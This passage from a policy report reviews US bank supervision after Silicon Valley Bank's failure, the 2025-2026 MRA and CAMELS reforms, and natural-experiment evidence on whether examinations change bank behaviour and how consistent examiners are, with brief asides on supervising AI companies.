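The new team had considered a downgrade as early as autumn 2021. It waited because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials wanted more evidence before reversing that judgment. Supervisors also thought the bank's profitability partly offset its weak management, and they gave it credit for progress. For example, the bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, but supervisors decided not to cite a violation because it was looking for one.

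Staff also told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing them. In 2021 they warned the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the review's summary, concludes that supervision was "too deliberative" and too focused on accumulating evidence.

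The review is limited because the Federal Reserve was judging itself, and Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the work, was criticizing policies that had begun under a predecessor. The review acknowledges that the effect of those policies is hard to judge. Tarullo adds that decisions can look worse once everybody knows the bank failed, and that the published record often doesn't show whether line examiners or their superiors caused a delay. But the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's changing risks.

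Finishing the memorandum might not have saved the bank, because the draft was meant to cover governance and liquidity management, not the losses on its bonds. An order in the summer of 2022 to raise more cash and test its emergency borrowing would have had a better chance of saving it, although few banks could survive withdrawals on the scale of March 2023.

The automatic triggers did not help, because prompt corrective action uses reported figures, and the bank's were well above the minimums. Accounting rules let the bank value bonds it intended to keep at roughly what it had paid for them, so it reported about $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022. At market prices, its equity was about negative $3 billion.

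### The industry's complaint

Bankers and supervisors draw different lessons from this record. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* argues that supervisors focused on the wrong things. It notes that the Federal Reserve spent more than 20,000 hours on Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 but did not respond adequately to the bank's two most dangerous risks. The bank's directors were reading about compliance programs and responses to findings when they should have been reading about interest rates.

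PwC also objects to what bankers call regulation through supervision. If examiners tell ten banks to organize their risk committees the same way, they have in effect made a rule, but without publishing a draft, inviting comments or giving anyone a practical way to challenge it in court. A bank that fixes a problem may also wait months or years for supervisors to close the finding.

PwC proposes going much further than changing what findings are about. Financially strong banks would identify their own problems and plan how to fix them, and supervisors would monitor those plans instead of conducting traditional examinations. PwC is a consultancy that works for banks, and the case of Silicon Valley Bank counts against its proposal. The bank's risk managers and outside consultants did not recognize that its year-long program to meet stricter standards was failing until supervisors began finding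 problems.

The complaint about secret rules is harder to dismiss, because findings are confidential and outsiders cannot check how many concern trivial paperwork. The Federal Reserve released many of its supervisory documents on Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank failed.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The agencies have accepted much of the industry's case. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve revised its ratings for large holding companies as part of a wider effort to focus supervision on material financial risk, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). A company with a single Deficient-1 rating, as Silicon Valley Bank's parent had, can now count as well managed.

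The OCC and the FDIC changed their findings by regulation. Their joint rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on September 1, took effect on November 2, 2026. Examiners may now issue an MRA on only two grounds. One is an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, and the agencies intend to use it only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones or those that cause customers more than minimal harm. The other is a practice that has both of these features:

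- It is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
- It has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to do so (or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk) under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions.

The agencies set a higher standard for an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual basis for a formal order when a bank has not broken a specific law. The practice must have already caused material harm or be "likely" to cause it. The agencies declined to define "likely" or "material" numerically, arguing that a percentage would give a false sense of precision. Examiners must support their conclusions with "objective facts and sound reasoning".

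Millbrook's analysts broke the bank's own policy, not a law. Examiners could therefore issue an MRA only if they could explain how late income checks might materially damage the bank, perhaps by showing that many borrowers earned too little to repay their loans in a recession. Otherwise they could offer a "supervisory observation", which Millbrook would be free to ignore.

The same test applies when examiners find a fault in a bank's AI. If a chatbot gives customers wrong answers without breaking a banking law or threatening the bank's finances, examiners can only make an observation. At banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the OCC and the FDIC will not issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer finance laws either, because another agency enforces those laws.

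The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Later leadership could reverse guidance more easily than a rule. The OCC also published its manual on MRAs for the first time, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports, so banks can now see the instructions examiners follow.

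The CAMELS revision is less advanced. The agencies proposed it in the Federal Register (2026) in May and took comments until August 17. The 1996 version applies until they adopt a new one. The proposal would end the special consideration given to management, the component that the agencies found had influenced composite ratings most. Weak risk management would generally justify a rating of 3 or worse only if it created material financial risk. Debevoise expects a CAMELS revision to last longer than the other changes because federal and state agencies have to cooperate to alter it.

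When examiners rate management, they now consider how well managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. The proposal would remove that factor, which would directly affect escalation. If Millbrook left an MRA uncorrected for two years, the delay by itself would no longer be a listed reason to lower its rating.

### Would the new rules have caught Silicon Valley Bank?

The OCC and the FDIC argue that a considerable rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so examiners could have issued a matter requiring attention (MRA) about a bank's vulnerability to one. The best argument for the reform is that examiners with fewer findings to write about data governance might have spent more time on the bank's bonds.

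Examiners could have issued that MRA under the old rules, but they underestimated the danger and thought they needed more proof. The new standard focuses them on the right subject, but it also requires them to explain how a weakness could cause material harm, which could make them wait longer before issuing one.

Critics of the rule told the agencies that once harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it, and that poor policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience. The case of Silicon Valley Bank gives the critics some support. Its new supervisors first noticed weak liquidity management and an ineffective board while its financial results still looked good. The three governance findings of May 2022 supported the only composite downgrade the bank received, which would have been harder to justify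 under the proposed CAMELS.

Tarullo agrees with part of the industry's complaint. He thinks supervisors should not quietly make existing rules stricter or prescribe how a bank organizes its governance. But he disagrees that doing less would solve the problem.

He also explains why even leaders who support supervision may not get good results from it. Senior officials cannot easily see what their examiners do inside a bank, so they give them detailed procedures and review their conclusions. Examiners who know that their superiors will check every step have a reason to follow the procedure and avoid the bold judgments that are the main reason to have supervisors. The new requirement for "objective facts and sound reasoning" could protect banks from arbitrary findings, but it also gives reviewers another reason to send an examiner back for more evidence.

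## Whether examinations change what firms do

Silicon Valley Bank failed with 31 examination findings unresolved, but one failure cannot show whether examinations usually work. Outsiders rarely hear about the problems that banks fix because examiners found them. To judge whether examinations change what firms do, researchers have to compare many firms and estimate what each would have done without an examination.

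### Why a plain comparison misleads

Supervisors spend most of their time on the firms that worry them. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used confidential records of US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that examinations more than doubled in frequency and length as a bank approached failure. A researcher who simply compared banks would therefore find that the most heavily examined ones fail most often.

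When supervisors visit weak banks more often, comparing failure rates can make effective visits look useless or even harmful. Suppose supervisors make extra visits to 20 weak banks but not to 80 sound ones, and four of the weak banks and one of the sound ones fail. The failure rate is 20% with extra visits and about 1% without. If eight of the weak banks would otherwise have failed, the visits saved four, but nobody can directly observe how many would have failed without them.

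Timing also makes the effect of supervision hard to measure. Rezende and Wu (2012), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, point out that examiners become stricter when the economy worsens and that legislators expand supervision after a crisis. In both cases, more supervision coincides with bad results that it did not cause.

The more convincing studies use natural experiments, in which an accident or a rule gives some firms more supervision than others for reasons unrelated to the firms' health.

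### What thrifts did when their supervisors left

One such accident happened in 1983. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were US lenders that mainly financed homes, and regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. That September, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, which had better flights. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and only two of the other 11 were field supervisors. Those two shared almost 500 thrifts, whereas later in the decade the usual maximum was three per supervisor.

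In this system, examiners employed by the head office in Washington checked the thrifts' books, while the regional supervisors judged the quality of loans and demanded corrections. The move therefore removed most of the people who acted on the examiners' findings. The number of examinations per thrift also fell by 28%, and most of those that remained lasted less than a day.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared the district's federally chartered thrifts with those elsewhere in the country, which had to follow the same rules. They measured how much each group changed after the move, so any permanent difference between the regions cancels out. As a share of assets, risky property investments such as construction loans grew by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the gap was more than 7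 points. The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% more than the others.

Early in 1986 the other regions agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners to the district for six weeks. Many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years, and the growth in additional risk stopped.

The unsupervised thrifts' reported capital ratios rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to other thrifts, which made them look as if they were becoming safer. But the ratios rose only because these thrifts made more use of items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which accounting rules let them count as capital. Without these items, their capital ratios fell by about 1 percentage point.

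Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund. They measured how strongly each kind of risk predicted failure at thrifts outside the district, then applied the results to the additional risks inside it. They have more direct evidence that the district's supervisors closed failing thrifts late. A year before failure, thrifts there were about three times as likely as failing thrifts elsewhere to be below the minimum capital requirement.

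Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the added risk, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas also took more risk than thrifts in neighboring Missouri, which belonged to another district, though the two states produced equally little oil. Commercial banks in the affected district, which shared its economy but had different supervisors, showed no similar change.

The study's main weakness is its extreme setting. Supervision almost disappeared just after Congress had allowed thrifts to make unfamiliar kinds of loans, and many thrifts had so little capital that their owners had little to lose from a gamble. Kandrac and Schlusche reply, in a passage that Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) quotes, that even a supervisor many people considered the most ineffectual in the country made a difference, so modern supervisors should too. That is a reasonable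 argument about the direction of the effect, but it does not show how much more risk banks would take if an agency lost, say, 30% of its examiners.

### More frequent visits and more attention

Smaller changes in supervision are harder to study, but the size limit for the 18-month examination cycle offers one opportunity, because banks just below and just above the limit are nearly identical except in how often examiners visit.

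Rezende and Wu compared banks on either side of the asset limit from 1997 to 2010, during which it rose from $250 million to $500 million. Shortening the gap between examinations by 100 days reduced the share of loans in serious arrears by 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 1.1%. It also raised banks' return on equity by 0.92 percentage points and their main risk-based capital ratio by 0.56 points.

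These effects are surprisingly large for a difference of about three months, and they come from a preliminary draft. They could also be skewed if another rule begins at the same size, or if cautious managers deliberately keep their banks below the limit. Even if the results are right, they concern small banks in good condition. The new limit of $6 billion is 12 times the highest one in the study, so the results are only a rough guide to what will happen at the banks that newly qualify.

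Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied how much attention supervisors give a bank rather than how often they examine it. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district tend to receive more of its supervisors' time, even when they are no larger than lower-ranked banks in other districts. The study matched these top-ranked banks with similar banks elsewhere. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and steadier results, and their performance fell less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The largest bank in a district may differ from its match in other ways, such as its ties to local businesses, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an accident like the move to Dallas.

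### Losses that banks had hidden

Banks have a reason to hide bad loans, because admitting a loss reduces their capital. If a bakery cannot pay €50,000 of interest, its bank can lend it the money to pay, a practice bankers call evergreening. The bank then reports a healthy loan and no loss, although the bakery's debt has grown.

Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied what happened when inspectors read such loan files, using the Bank of Italy's inspections of small mutual banks from 2010 to 2017. The supervisor listed about 143 banks a year as eligible for inspection, and these were generally weaker than the rest. A computer program ranked them, and inspectors visited about 77. The number of visits in each part of the country depended on how many inspectors were available. The other 66 or so banks serve as a comparison group, since the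 supervisor also considered them worth inspecting.

Italian mutual banks could not prepare for the inspections, which came as a surprise. A team of about five inspectors would arrive and read a bank's loan applications, internal documents and emails with borrowers. By contrast, banks know the dates of stress tests, and Passalacqua and colleagues cite evidence that they move into safer investments beforehand and move back afterwards.

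Inspected banks increased the loans they recorded as bad by about 3.6%, almost all within a quarter of the visit. Their total lending fell by about 2.3%, then recovered after seven quarters. Only weak borrowers lost credit, while healthy firms received more and used it to invest and hire. Board members at inspected banks were also more likely to leave, and the banks hired more staff to monitor and control their business.

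Part of the result about weak borrowers follows from how the researchers defined them. They counted a firm as weak if an inspected bank reclassified the firm's loan as bad within a quarter of the inspection, and a bank will naturally lend less to a firm whose loan it has just declared bad. But they found a similar pattern when they defined weakness by the firms' own accounts and productivity, which suggests that inspectors were redirecting credit as well as relabeling loans.

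A larger uncertainty is how the Bank of Italy chose which banks to inspect. Its ranking rule is secret, and supervisors added about seven banks a year by hand, sometimes after a tip from a whistleblower. Passalacqua and colleagues found no important differences between inspected and uninspected banks before the visits. They also got similar results when they compared only inspected banks, by month of visit. The Italian banks were all small, but Bonfim and colleagues found that inspections of Portugal's eight largest banks also reduced lending to failing firms.

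In the United States, examinations have a similar effect on banks' accounts. Correia and colleagues found that 30% of on-site examinations of banks within a year of failure led to a downward revision of the bank's reported equity in the next quarter, compared with 3% for banks that survived. In the five years before failure, a typical failing bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by about 9 percentage points, and roughly 4 of those points came from revisions to reports it had already filed.

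These are correlations, and a bank close to failure would have had to admit some of the losses eventually. But the revisions matter for the prompt corrective action law, whose triggers depend on reported capital. If examiners did not force banks to correct their figures, the law would take effect even later. With the corrections, it still applied to only about a quarter of failing banks before they closed.

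### Strict and lenient supervision in a crisis

Correia and colleagues also found a natural experiment in the financial crisis. State and federal examiners take turns leading the examinations of many state-chartered banks. Agarwal and colleagues had shown in 2014 that federal examiners tend to give the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do. A bank whose last examination before the crisis was state-led was therefore likely to face a stricter examiner soon after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, simply because it was the federal examiners' turn.

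That turn had lasting consequences because supervisors were short of staff and concentrated on banks they already knew to be in trouble. A bank that got a poor rating early therefore continued to attract attention. Banks under stricter supervision reported more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where the average failure rate was 3.4%.

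A higher failure rate can reflect stricter supervision, because a US bank usually fails when the authorities decide to close it. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers to close banks. Correia and colleagues therefore interpret the additional failures as closures of banks that lenient supervisors would have left open. Some of those banks might have recovered, but the study cannot show which ones.

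Closing a bank sooner should save money. Correia and colleagues presented results in 2026 in which strict supervision led to closure about 432 days earlier and reduced the insurance fund's loss by about 9 percentage points of the bank's assets, from an average of 22%. Both estimates are based on only 116 failures. The 95% confidence interval for the timing runs from about two months to more than two years, and the evidence for the saving is even weaker. Strict supervisors also close some banks that are in better condition, which lowers the average loss even if the loss on any given bank stays the same.

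Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) used a different method that covers ordinary years as well as the crisis. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, they examined ratings of 2,593 companies that own US banks, from 2005 to 2023. Their model predicted each rating from earlier ratings, financial accounts and market prices, and explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. They then looked at what companies did when the actual rating differed from the prediction.

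A company's assets fell by 5.9% and its capital ratios rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points after a rating one full grade tougher than predicted. Bad loans, which averaged 1.3%, later rose by about 0.1 percentage points after unexpectedly lenient ratings. The average gap between actual and predicted ratings was only a little over a fifth of a grade, so if the effect is proportional, a typical tougher-than-predicted rating would reduce assets by about 1.3%.

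The effect of a rating is hard to isolate because examiners and managers may be reacting to the same news. If an examiner discovers that a bank's biggest borrower is in trouble, the rating will be worse than public data predict. But the managers also know about the borrower and might have cut lending without any rating. Beyhaghi and colleagues show that the results hold after adjusting for some examiners being tougher than others. That adjustment still leaves the ratings that depend most on inside knowledge, which are the most exposed to this problem. The rotation study largely avoids the problem because who examines a bank depends on the calendar.

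Both studies mostly cover banks that weakened slowly as loans went bad. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a Columbia SIPA presentation to bank supervision researchers, warns that the next crisis may look different. Stricter recognition of bad loans would not have helped Silicon Valley Bank, whose losses were on bonds.

### Visits compared with work from a desk

On-site examinations take more time than reviews of reports, so supervisors need to know what the extra time achieves. After becoming worried about loans on offices, shops and other commercial property, the European Central Bank (ECB) inspected some large banks on site in 2021 and 2022 and reviewed others from a distance, which gave it a chance to compare the two methods.

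In *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis compared both groups with 44 large banks that had neither. They measured each bank's coverage ratio, the amount set aside for losses as a share of its bad commercial property loans.

| | On-site inspection | Desk review |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 22 | 15 |
| Corrective measures per bank | 13.5 | 5.1 |
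| Share of measures rated high or very high in severity | 60% | 28% |
| Largest effect on the coverage ratio | About 20 percentage points, after six quarters | About 12 percentage points, after two quarters |
| How long the effect was clear | Up to about nine quarters | Two quarters |

These effects are relative to the comparison group, whose coverage ratios were falling as the property market weakened. The inspected banks mostly kept theirs steady.

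The ECB chose which banks to inspect according to risk, so Jo and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than proof of cause. The groups are small, and the average effect of inspections becomes statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between banks. Some of the increase may also be mechanical. If inspectors order a bank to set aside more money, its coverage ratio rises whether or not its managers have become more careful.

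The table shows that inspectors demanded more than twice as many corrections as desk reviewers did, and more serious ones, which may also explain the difference. The study cannot separate the effect of being inside the bank from the effect of making stronger demands. Still, inspectors may be able to make stronger demands because they have seen the loan files.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a second test, because examiners stopped visiting banks. In *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, Shin compared US banks near their supervisor's field office with banks farther away, where the loss of visits should have mattered more because examiners had fewer other ways to learn about them. The distant banks moved into riskier assets and became less cautious about preparing for loan losses. Those that took more risk with their loans were also less profitable, especially if they had little capital. However,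 distant banks probably serve more rural areas, where the pandemic may have affected borrowers differently, so the loss of visits may not fully explain these results.

Beyhaghi and colleagues found that visits also affect ratings. The gap between a rating and their model's prediction was larger when the rating was based on on-site work, by about 12% of the average gap. Nearly all of this difference came from privately held companies. Visits made little difference for companies with traded shares, which have to publish much more information.

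But supervisors can change what banks do without visiting them. Brazil's central bank uses software to search the data that banks report, and its supervisors act on the problems the software finds. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* that these actions led banks to reveal inconsistencies in their reported credit risk and to lend less to weak firms. The Italian inspections had similar results. A desk review may therefore work well if the data are detailed and supervisors demand corrections.

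AI companies' records are mostly digital and easy to read remotely, and the Brazilian results suggest that a supervisor could achieve something without an office inside the company. But many AI companies publish little about how they use their own models internally, which makes them more like the privately held banks, where examiners learned the most from visits.

### Why cross-country studies disagree

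Some well-known research reaches a much less favorable conclusion. In the 2000s, James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine compared banking laws around the world. Levine summarized this work in 2005, writing in a passage that Rezende and Wu quote that for most countries "strengthening official supervisory powers will make things worse, not better". Stronger powers were associated with less developed banking and more corruption in lending, except in a small group of countries with the best political institutions.

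This can be true alongside the natural experiments partly because Barth, Caprio and Levine measured something different, the powers that supervisors had in law. When the thrift supervisors left Little Rock, the law did not change, so an index of legal powers would have shown the same score before and after. *On-site audits, enforcement actions, and bank risk-taking* (Delis and Staikouras, 2009) makes a similar point about the United States, which ranked near the top of such an index shortly before the financial crisis began there.

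Political institutions also matter, because an official who can threaten a bank with penalties can make it fix its accounts or make it lend to the official's friends. The natural experiments come from the United States and Europe, so they provide little evidence about countries where nobody would stop officials from directing loans to their friends. They also concern supervisors who already had strong powers and differed in how much they used them, not supervisors who received new powers.

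Delis and Staikouras tried to measure how much bank supervisors used their powers, instead of what powers the law gave them. They counted on-site examinations and penalties per bank in 17 countries from 1998 to 2007. More penalties were associated with less risk. Risk at first rose with the number of examinations, and fell only once they became frequent. Most Western countries conducted far fewer examinations than the number at which risk began to fall.

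A more likely explanation for this result is that supervisors send more examiners when banks look weak, not that a few more examinations make banks in those countries riskier. The count also treats a brief visit and a three-month inspection as equal. With only 145 country-year observations and no natural experiment, the study cannot settle the question. Its result on penalties does fit the evidence from Italy and the ECB that banks respond when supervisors can make demands.

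### What the bank studies leave open about insurers

All of these studies concern banks or thrifts, so they do not show whether financial examinations make insurers' reserves more accurate, or whether market conduct examinations make insurers treat claimants better. Insurers have similar reasons to hide losses, since a low estimate of future claims makes them look healthier. But most insurers can go five years between financial examinations, so any effect has much longer to fade.

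Researchers could test whether examinations make insurers' reserves more accurate. An insurer sets reserves by estimating what its claims will cost, and several years later researchers can compare that estimate with the actual payments. If examinations work, estimates made soon after one should be more accurate than those made long after. When an examination is scheduled because of the five-year limit rather than a regulator's concerns, its timing would be nearly as useful for isolating the effect as the federal-state rotation at banks.

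Market conduct is harder to study because complaints often trigger examinations. Suppose an insurer receives 200 complaints in the year after a wildfire, regulators examine it, and it receives 80 the following year. Many of the complaints would have stopped anyway as the insurer settled its wildfire claims. A fair test would need a second insurer with a similar surge in complaints but no examination.

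California's examination of State Farm General shows a narrower effect. It clearly changed the outcome for the claimants who received additional payments, but only the company's later files will show whether it handles the next wildfire better.

### What examinations cost

Reduced lending is the drawback of strict supervision that researchers have measured most carefully. In the rotation study, strict supervision reduced banks' loan growth between mid-2008 and the end of 2013 by 5.8 percentage points, compared with average growth of 14%. Branch growth was 3.1 points lower and staff growth 2.1 points lower. Some of the missing loans would have gone to borrowers who could never repay. But ordinary business loans, which defaulted less often than other loans, also fell by 6.5 points, so some sound companies probably lost credit during a recession.

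Correia and colleagues conclude that temporary leniency can sometimes be justified in a crisis. The danger is that a supervisor who expects to be lenient in a crisis has less reason to record a loss when the crisis begins. Thrift supervisors in Dallas left insolvent lenders open, and the eventual cost was higher.

Other studies find less harm or none. The fall in lending at inspected Italian banks was temporary and affected only weak firms. But employment initially dropped in provinces with many inspected banks as failing firms closed, and it took about two years for new jobs to outnumber the lost ones. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found no loss of growth from additional supervisory attention. Granja and Leuz, whose work Correia and colleagues summarize, found that supervision could increase lending by pushing banks to correct poor management.

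These results differ partly because the interventions differed. An Italian inspection was a single visit, after which a bank could rebuild. A US bank that met a strict examiner in 2009 often stayed under pressure for years. Capital was also scarce during the crisis. A bank that has to admit a $10 million loss can keep lending if investors will replace the money, but otherwise it has to shrink.

The public also pays for examiners, although banks cover much of the cost through fees. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite spending on supervision of $1.84 billion at the Federal Reserve in 2019, $965 million at the OCC in the same fiscal year and a budget of $1.06 billion at the FDIC for 2020, or about $3.9 billion a year in total. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lack of thrift supervisors in one region for about two years cost over twice as much, more than $10 billion in 2018 prices. This comparison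 overstates the usual value of supervision, because the lapse came just before the worst wave of thrift failures and might have cost very little in a calm decade.

Neither agency budgets nor the lending studies count the time that bank employees spend finding documents, answering questions and correcting the problems examiners find. Total hours alone would not show how much of this work was worth doing, because they would include both time spent finding a bad loan that would have cost far more later and time spent on paperwork that changes nothing.

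## How accurate and independent examiners are

After an unexpectedly harsh rating, a bank tends to raise its capital and lend less, whether or not the rating is right. Sound borrowers lose loans when an examiner is too strict, and a weak bank carries on as before when the examiner is too lenient. Examinations therefore do good only if examiners are usually right and ratings depend more on a bank's condition than on which examiner visited.

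### Whether examiners learn anything new

US banks file public accounts every quarter, and investors in the larger ones study them closely. Berger and Davies, in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, used share prices to test whether examiners learn anything that investors don't already know. They took institutions whose shares traded on major exchanges from 1985 to 1989 and compared how each share moved around the time of an examination with how it was expected to move, given movements in the wider market. If a share was expected to rise by 2% but fell by 3%, the shortfall was 5 percentage points.

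Downgrades revealed substantial bad news. The ratings are secret, but Berger and Davies found signs that some of the news reached investors through the banks' next quarterly reports. When a rating stayed the same, the examination barely affected the share price, so investors seemed to care little that officials had checked the books.

Examiners can know about a bank's problems before investors do, but Berger, Davies and Mark Flannery later found that supervisors' assessments were generally less accurate than share and bond prices at predicting how bank holding companies would perform. Examiners are probably more useful at small banks, which have no traded shares and few outsiders watching them.

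Correia and colleagues found that CAMELS ratings strongly predict which banks will fail within a year, the outcome supervisors most want to foresee. In a comment on the study, Tomy (2026) calls this a low bar, because a simple formula based on company accounts can predict bankruptcy a year ahead with 95% accuracy. Examiners may also wait to give a 5, the worst rating, until the bank is obviously going to fail. And since the authorities usually decide when a bank closes, a 5 partly predicts their own decision.

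From 1995, FDIC examiners filled in a questionnaire after each examination. They rated the risk in the bank's lending practices as low, medium or high and noted how often the bank did risky things, such as renewing loans without requiring any repayment of principal. *Bank Loan Underwriting Practices* (O'Keefe, Olin and Richardson, 2003), an FDIC study, checked nearly 7,000 of these questionnaires against later events. Banks whose lending practices were rated high-risk later had more bad loans. Adding the answers to the FDIC's statistical model, which used 12 financial ratios, also improved its predictions of the next CAMELS rating.

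Most of that improvement disappeared once the model included the bank's current rating, because examiners had already considered its lending practices when setting that rating. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore see the questionnaire mainly as a way to diagnose why a bank is in trouble. Predicting the next rating is a slightly circular test, since one examiner's opinion may predict another's without either being right. The result for bad loans is more convincing because the banks reported those loans themselves. Both tests cover a calm period with few bank failures.

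### How quickly a rating goes stale

A rating describes a bank on one date. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, measured how quickly that description becomes less useful. (CAMEL became CAMELS in 1997, when regulators added sensitivity to market risk.) They compared ratings with a simple off-site model that used seven figures from each bank's public accounts, including its capital, overdue loans and income. They ranked 9,880 banks by each method as of the end of 1987, then counted how many of the banks that failed between April 1988 and March 1990 were in the worst 10%.

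| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures in the worst 10% by rating | Failures in the worst 10% by off-site model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| All of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Examiners' ratings predicted failures slightly better than the model when the ratings were no more than two quarters old, but older ratings did worse than the model. Across all 9,880 banks, the model identified about 34 more of the 244 failures than the ratings did. Neither method was accurate enough to justify closing a bank. Of the 988 banks in the worst-rated 10%, more than 800 survived.

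These results do not show that supervisors could rely on the model and stop visiting banks, because the model uses accounts that examinations help to keep accurate. Cole and Gunther also note that such a model typically needs data on 50 to 100 failures. Nobody has a comparable record of failures at AI developers, so a supervisor of AI could not yet build an early-warning model like this and would depend more on visits.

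Hirtle and Lopez asked whether an old rating still helps a supervisor who already has the bank's latest accounts. They built two models to predict a bank's next rating, one using only the accounts and the other adding the previous rating and its age. Lopez (1999) reports in *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* that the old rating improved the predictions for 6 to 12 quarters. For banks rated 3 or worse, it helped for only 3 to 6 quarters. Ratings also stopped being useful sooner in 1990 and 1991, when many banks were in trouble, than in the calmer years that followed.

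The two studies are compatible. A supervisor with only one source should prefer current accounts once a rating is more than two quarters old, but a supervisor with both should keep using the rating for at least another year. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) conclude that annual examinations are reasonable, especially when the industry is under stress. On an 18-month cycle, or six quarters, a small bank's rating may be nearly worthless in a bad period by the time examiners return. Most insurers can go five years, or 20 quarters, between financial examinations. These studies did not measure how quickly insurance examinations become outdated, but their results would have to stay informative much longer than bank ratings do to be useful for that long.

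### Whether examiners agree

State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, which also lets researchers compare the two groups directly. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often, so a bank's rating could fall and then rise again.

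On average, federal examiners rate banks about a tenth of a grade worse than state examiners do, as if they rated one bank in ten a full grade worse and agreed on the rest. That difference matters to a bank on the border between a 2 and a 3.

A gap alone does not show who is right, but banks that state examiners had treated more leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues 2013, an earlier version of the paper). Either the state examiners were missing problems or their leniency was letting problems grow. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on the first version. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks, and state regulators suspected bias.

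Individual examiners differ too, even within the same agency. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 13,020 examinations led by 2,272 examiners between 1998 and 2020. No two examiners rated the same bank at the same time, so the study relied on examiners rotating between banks. If an examiner gives harsher ratings than the banks' accounts predict at one bank after another, and agencies assign banks more or less by chance, the harshness must come from the examiner.

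They estimate that at each examination, a bank that would otherwise get a 2 has a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse, and a 5% chance of getting a 1, because of who examines it. Out of 1,000 such banks, about 42 would get more scrutiny than they need and 50 would get less. These errors don't cancel out, because leniency at one bank does not help another that was treated too harshly. If the examiner's effect is independent each time, a bank has about a 19% chance of getting at least one undeserved rating of 3 or worse in five examinations.

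Much of the disagreement comes from how examiners combine the six component ratings into an overall rating. Suppose two examiners both give a bank a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else. If one gives management 60% of the weight, the average is 2.6, which rounds to 3. If the other gives it 30%, the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2.

On average, examiners put about half the weight on management, the most subjective component. This can be the right choice. Silicon Valley Bank had these component ratings when it received its 3 in 2022, and the weight on management produced the warning. Economists at the OCC also found that management ratings from 1984 to 2020 helped predict bank performance. But Agarwal and colleagues found that a different weighting of the same six components predicted changes in loan performance better than the examiners' composite ratings. Their results support reducing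 the weight on management but not eliminating it.

Examiners' strictness also changes over time. During the financial crisis, ratings of bank holding companies were on average 0.28 grades more lenient than Beyhaghi and colleagues' model predicted. By 2014, after Congress had tightened banking law, they were 0.08 grades stricter. Ratings became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. The swing of 0.36 grades between the crisis and 2014 is more than three times the gap between federal and state examiners. Swapping one examiner for another would not remove it, because most examiners became stricter or more lenient at the same time.

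Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from examiners knowing more about a bank. Ratings by examiners based within 50 miles of a bank differ more from the model's predictions than ratings by more distant examiners do. Beyhaghi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that nearby examiners learn more. Tomy objects that the unexplained part of a rating also contains random error and anything the model left out. A nearby examiner might also be friendlier with the bank's managers, which would also move the rating away from the prediction.

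### Whether examiners do the work

Ratings don't show whether an examiner read the loan files carefully. After a wave of bank failures, the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), looked at the examiners' working papers.

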